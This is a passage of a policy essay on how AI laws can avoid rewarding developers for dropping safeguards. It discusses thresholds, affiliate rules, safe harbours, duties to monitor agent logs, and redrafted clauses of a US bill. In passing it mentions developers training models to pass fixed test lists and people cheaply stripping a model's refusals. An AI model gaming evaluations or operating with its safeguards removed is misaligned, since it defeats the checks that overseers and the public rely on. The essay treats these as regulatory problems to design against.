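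A report alone leaves the developer to decide whether to release the model. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticised the bill for this, arguing that companies with a strong incentive to release a risky model should perhaps not be the ones to judge whether its benefits justify the risk. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 is stricter. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that it would prohibit deployment of a covered model, explicitly including open-source release, unless the developer takes part in a federal evaluation programme.

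Any such gate depends on the agency having enough staff to run it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that a proposed requirement involving CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would bind only in proportion to the centre's capacity. The drafter also has to decide what happens if the agency misses its deadline. If the developer may then go ahead, as chemical manufacturers could under the 1976 law, models will go ahead unreviewed whenever the agency is overworked. Requiring the developer to keep waiting prevents this, but it also delays harmless models.

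### Replace a notch with gradual duties, and count affiliates

Britain removed some large jumps from its tax on house purchases. Until December 2014, a buyer of a £250,000 house paid 1% in stamp duty, or £2,500, while a buyer who paid one pound more owed 3% of the whole price, or £7,500. *Housing Market Responses to Transaction Taxes* (Best and Kleven, 2018) found that sales clustered just below such thresholds. In December 2014, the government changed the tax so that each higher rate applied only to the part of the price above its threshold, which meant the extra pound added five pence to the buyer's tax.

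AI duties are harder to phase in than taxes, since a company can't commission a fraction of an audit. But a rule could require an audit every three years at first and every year for larger developers, or start with one model and extend to all of them.

Smaller steps may do little to preserve safety work if the measure still counts it. In the earlier example, a $5 million jump in duties changed the decision of a developer that valued $15 million of safety work at between $15 million and $20 million. If five steps of $1 million replaced the jump, each would change the decision only of developers that valued the work at less than $16 million. But about five times as many developers would be close to a step, so the total safety work lost might hardly fall. Gradual duties therefore work best together with the first repair.

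Companies can also qualify as small by splitting themselves up. California's affiliate rule does not cover a startup in which a larger company holds only a minority stake. The EU's definition of a small enterprise adds all of a majority owner's figures to the firm's own, and a proportional share of the figures of an owner holding between 25% and 50%. If the FRONTIER Act used that method, a startup that had spent $800 million on AI and was 30% owned by a company that had spent $2 billion would count as having spent $1.4 billion.

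A test based on share ownership may be unfair to a startup whose investor gives it money but no help with compliance. The EU partly deals with this by disregarding some stakes held by venture capital funds and universities. The test also fails when a larger company owns no shares but pays for access to the model.

### Replace actual knowledge with a duty to look

If a duty begins only when an actor knows something, the drafter can add a duty to find out. REACH does this for chemicals by keeping untested ones off the market. Banking is a closer precedent for AI monitoring, because banks have to watch what their customers do. American banks must run programmes to detect money laundering, and can't defend a missed case by saying they never checked.

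The main drawback is too many reports. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 financial year. A 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, found that law enforcement followed up about 4% of its members' reports. The institute had an interest in a low figure, and a report that nobody follows up at once may help an investigation later. But a bank risks a penalty if it misses a case and loses little by reporting an innocent customer, so it has reason to report whenever it is in doubt.

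A drafter can reduce this pressure by penalizing developers for failing to look for problems rather than for each one they miss. A duty to look can still fail if a developer does it carelessly, for example by storing logs that nobody reads. Monitoring also intrudes on users' privacy, though this objection is much weaker for logs of what a developer's own AI agents do on its internal systems, because those logs contain few outsiders' conversations.

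### Let safety upgrades keep an older system's status

A drafter can stop grandfathering from discouraging fixes by specifying that safety improvements don't end the exemption. The US Food and Drug Administration takes this approach with medical devices. A manufacturer that changes a device's software solely to strengthen its cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device, usually doesn't need new clearance.

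The word "solely" matters because companies can bundle a fix with other changes. In 2002 the EPA exempted pollution-control projects from new source review, including projects that cut one pollutant but increased another. A federal appeals court struck the exemption down in 2005 because the Clean Air Act did not allow it. Similarly, a company might replace the model inside its recruitment software to make the ranking fairer, but if the new model also gave the software new abilities, the fix would be hard to separate from the upgrade.

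This repair also makes an exemption last longer, since the company no longer has to choose between fixing its product and staying exempt. A final deadline, like the EU's 2030 date for systems used by public authorities, limits how long the exemption can last.

### Forbid the removal of a safeguard

A rule can also make removing a required safeguard an offence. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers of generative AI to put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems create, so that software can identify the content as AI-generated. A company that licenses such a system could switch the mark off.

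California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* requires the provider to bind licensees by contract to keep the system able to add the mark. The provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled this capability, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The rule is now in force, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

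The licensee gains nothing lawful by removing the safeguard, because removal starts a duty instead of ending one. The weakness is that the provider's duty to revoke the licence depends on what the provider knows, so a provider that never checks its licensees' output never has to cut off a paying customer. Requiring providers to test a sample of that output each year would close the gap. The penalties are also uneven. A provider that violates California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* faces $5,000 for each violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. For a licensee that continues after losing its licence, the act's digest lists only an injunction and legal costs.

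The clause works poorly for models with open weights. Many open licences are irrevocable, and a provider that has published its weights often doesn't know who uses them. A law could instead forbid anyone to remove the safeguard, as the Clean Air Act does for vehicle pollution controls. The Act also bans the sale of parts designed to defeat those controls. Yet in 2020 the EPA estimated that owners had removed them from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over about a decade. Someone who spends $200 removing a model's refusals at home is much harder to find than the owner of a truck, which has a number plate and goes to a garage. A ban would therefore mainly affect companies that sell or host the altered model. It would also need an exception for researchers who remove safeguards to study them.

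### Safe harbours

All these repairs threaten actors that drop a safeguard. A safe harbour instead protects those that keep one, which is especially useful when looking for problems would otherwise create legal risk. Five examples protect quite different things:

| Safe harbour | What the actor does | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230(c)(2), US | Removes objectionable material in good faith | Nobody can hold it liable for the removal |
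| Article 7, EU Digital Services Act | Searches diligently, in good faith, for illegal content | It doesn't lose its existing immunity just for searching |
| Federal Rule of Evidence 407, US | Makes a repair after an injury | The victim can't use the repair to prove fault |
| Texas's AI act | Discovers its own violation, for instance by testing | A court may not find it liable |
| Environmental audit policy, US | Finds, reports and corrects its own violation | The agency waives or cuts the punitive part of the fine |

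Section 230(c)(2), part of Congress's answer to the Prodigy ruling, gives a service no positive reason to moderate, since the law also protects services that do nothing. It also leaves users little recourse when a service mistakenly removes a harmless post in good faith.

The EU's version keeps more pressure on the service. A company that hosts other people's content is immune only while it doesn't know that particular content is illegal, or if it removes that content quickly after finding out. Under Article 7, searching for illegal content doesn't end the company's immunity for everything else, but the company has to act on any illegal post it finds. A company may still avoid searching so that it doesn't learn of illegal posts, or may delete lawful posts to be safe.

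The American evidence rule gives developers less protection. If a chatbot gives a user dangerous advice and the developer then adds a filter, the injured user can still sue but can't present the filter as proof that the developer was negligent or the product defective. The user can present it for other purposes, such as showing that a filter was feasible if the developer denies it. The rule covers only measures taken after the injury, so it doesn't help a developer that tests a model before release and records a fault. Many courts also admit the company's internal investigation of what went wrong, because an investigation is not itself a repair.

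Texas goes furthest. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with certain harmful intentions, such as inciting self-harm. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. It also has a defence if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised risk-management framework. The clause sets no standard for the testing and does not itself require the company to correct the violation. A separate provision gives companies 60 days to correct a violation after the attorney general notifies them.

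The Texas defence probably matters less than its wording suggests. The act targets intentional conduct, so few companies will discover by testing that they have violated it. The same defence would be much more powerful and more dangerous in a law against careless conduct.

### What happened when polluters reported themselves

The best evidence comes from the US environmental audit policy, which the EPA adopted in 1995 and revised in 2000. A company that finds a violation through its own systematic audits, reports it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60 days pays no punitive fine, but it still has to give up any significant profit from the violation. If a factory saved $200,000 by installing a filter late and would otherwise have faced a further $300,000 punitive fine, it pays only the $200,000. The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that cause serious harm, and problems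 the company was legally required to monitor for.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) studied facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. On average, those that reported violations and committed to policing themselves went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less. But only facilities that already had clean records improved significantly, and regulators did not significantly relax their scrutiny of those with poor records.

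In the journal version, Toffel and Short (2011) again found that regulators shifted their attention away from companies that reported themselves. They also found that these companies improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the reduced scrutiny seems to have been warranted. However, companies chose whether to report, and some may have done so because they had already decided to improve. The results are therefore stronger evidence that regulators can use self-reports to decide whom to trust than that offering the safe harbour made companies more careful.

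Between 1994 and 1999, more than 90% of the violations companies disclosed concerned reporting and record-keeping. This is partly because the policy excludes the most harmful violations. But companies also had little reason to report an expensive problem that inspectors might never find.

An AI regulator would have trouble copying the part of the EPA's approach that worked. The EPA could check a factory's record over many years, but most frontier developers have had reporting duties for only a year or so. Until they have longer records, a regulator can't reserve lighter inspections for developers that have earned them.

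### How a safe harbour can reward token tests

Toffel and Short explain that a precaution signals that a company is careful only if a careless company would find it too expensive to imitate. They give the example of WasteWise, an EPA programme in which membership revealed very little, because companies could join by completing a short form and setting whatever goals they liked.

A legal reward for cheap precautions can do worse than reveal nothing. In this invented example, a developer decides how to test a model before release, and all figures are in millions of euros:

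| | Cost of the test | Expected harm to others | Developer's total cost with full liability | If any test gives protection | If only a thorough test does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Token test | 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| Thorough test | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

With full liability, the developer tests thoroughly because that is the cheapest option. A safe harbour for any test makes a token test the cheapest option, so expected harm rises from €4 million to €10 million. If the safe harbour requires a thorough test, the developer tests thoroughly, as it would have under full liability, but the victims bear the remaining €4 million in expected harm.

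No safe harbour is needed in this case, but one becomes useful when testing itself creates liability. If nobody has tested the model, victims may struggle to prove their claims and recover only €3 million of the €10 million. The developer then pays €3 million if it doesn't test and €6 million if it tests thoroughly and keeps the results, so it doesn't test. Protection for thorough tests lowers the €6 million to €2 million, so the developer tests. Before offering protection, a drafter should therefore find out whether fear of creating evidence is what stops developers from testing.

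"Thorough" is hard to define. A fixed list of tests goes out of date, and developers can train their models to pass it. The audit policy instead requires a company to admit a real violation and correct it, which is harder to fake. A regulator can also repeat a random sample of the tests. It should be cautious about withdrawing protection just because a test found nothing, since a safe model would also pass.

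Legal protection for outside testers needs the same care. According to PolicyRisk's *HR 9925*, the FRONTIER Act would give licensed verification organisations broad immunity from lawsuits, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Few organisations might agree to assess a model that could cause a catastrophe without immunity, but immunity also gives a careless verifier less to fear, and developers may prefer one that asks few questions. The July text partly compensates by requiring the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

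Narrow protection is generally safer than broad protection. Waiving a fine for a late report does the public little harm, but cancelling victims' claims removes much of a developer's reason to take care. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise says that liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, would attach consequences to a developer's other obligations. It also notes that nobody has yet turned that principle into a workable standard.

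### Three clauses redrafted

The first and third redrafts are based on the FRONTIER Act's July text, so a drafter would have to adapt them to the revised bill.

The spending definition counts security and evaluation. It could instead read:

> Spending on AI includes development, training, fine-tuning and modification. It excludes the cost of work done solely to secure a model or evaluate its risks, up to 5% of the developer's total.

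The threshold would fall from $1 billion to $960 million to keep roughly the same developers in the large tier. The hypothetical developer that spent $970 million on building models and $40 million on security and evaluation would count as spending $970 million. Cutting the $40 million to $25 million would not change that figure, so the developer would stay in the large tier and keep its duties.

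The 5% cap limits relabelling: a developer that spends $1.1 billion on ordinary work can exclude at most $55 million by calling it evaluation, and so stays well above the threshold. But spending over 5% counts again, so the old incentive returns for a developer that spends unusually heavily on safety. Safety training also still counts as fine-tuning, so the test gives a different result for it, though developers have commercial reasons to keep that training.

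For open-weight models, the starting point is the White House framework's reported definition, which covers only closed-source models. A binding rule could instead provide:

> This rule applies to every model above the capability threshold, however its developer plans to release it. The developer shall submit a risk assessment 30 days before outsiders can use the model or copy its weights. If the weights will be public, the assessment shall cover the model with its safeguards removed. Duties to monitor users apply to copies that the developer or its affiliates run.

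A developer that switches from a monitored service to publication must still assess the model and is now exempt only from monitoring. Suppose €1.5 million of the €2 million that the exemption saved in the earlier example came from avoiding the assessment. Publishing is then worth €5.5 million instead of €7 million, so the developer that valued control at €6 million keeps control. A developer that valued control at €5.3 million would still switch, unless assessing the model without its safeguards cost at least €0.2 million more.

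Outside testers need access before the 30 days end. Under the FRONTIER Act, sharing a model primarily for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. The same exception would work here, though a developer could try to describe a preview for paying customers as an evaluation.

The incident-reporting trigger gives a developer 72 hours after it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The duty is broad in other ways. As *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm at all. But when nobody is hurt, the only evidence may be in the developer's logs. A redraft could add:

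> A frontier developer shall record what its models do on systems it controls, keep the records for 90 days and review them weekly. The 72 hours begin when the developer learns of such facts, or when a proper review would have revealed them.

A developer that deletes its logs may never have anything to report under the July text, but the redraft makes the deletion itself a violation. The penalty for missing records has to be about as high as the penalty for a missing report, or a developer with something to hide would delete the records and pay the smaller fine. The bill's maximum penalty of $1 million a day covers every duty in its reporting section, so placing the new sentences there would apply the same maximum to missing records.

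Developers would have to pay for storage and for staff to review the logs, and a weekly review could become a formality. A developer could also end most of the duty by publishing the weights and closing the service, because it would no longer control the systems running the model. The second redraft covers part of that gap by requiring an assessment beforehand. The July text covers another part by letting members of the public report incidents confidentially, so officials could hear about a downloaded copy from someone other than its developer.

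### When to leave an exemption alone

An exemption can fail the test and still not be worth repairing. If the reward is tiny compared with what actors lose by dropping the safeguard, a repair makes the rule longer without changing anyone's conduct. For example, few drone owners would take off their propeller guards to save a $5 registration fee.

A repair can also cost more than the harm it prevents. Suppose an exemption covers 200 small developers, and ending it would cost each of them €20,000 a year, or €4 million a year in total. If two of them have dropped a safeguard to qualify, and each adds €500,000 of expected harm a year, ending the exemption would prevent at most €1 million of harm a year, so it would be better to keep it. A repair becomes worthwhile if one of the 200 models has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of contributing to a €10 billion attack that the safeguard would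 have prevented, which adds €10 million of expected harm a year. Even then, a carve-back for that model would cost far less than ending the exemption for all 200 developers.

Some exemptions protect something that a repair would destroy. A duty to look for crimes in private conversations may catch a few attackers, but only by exposing millions of people to surveillance. Requiring hobbyists to keep logs could make them give up the hobby. In such cases a drafter may reasonably accept that a few actors will exploit the exemption.

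Often the drafter won't know how many developers will remove safeguards to qualify for the exemption. A simple response is to keep the exemption but require each developer that uses it to file a short notice stating which model it covers, which tests the developer ran and whether the developer has recently stopped monitoring or hosting the model. The legislature can also make the exemption expire after a set period, perhaps two years, unless legislators vote to renew it. The notices would give them some evidence for that vote, though the developers with the most to hide would be the least likely to file accurate ones.
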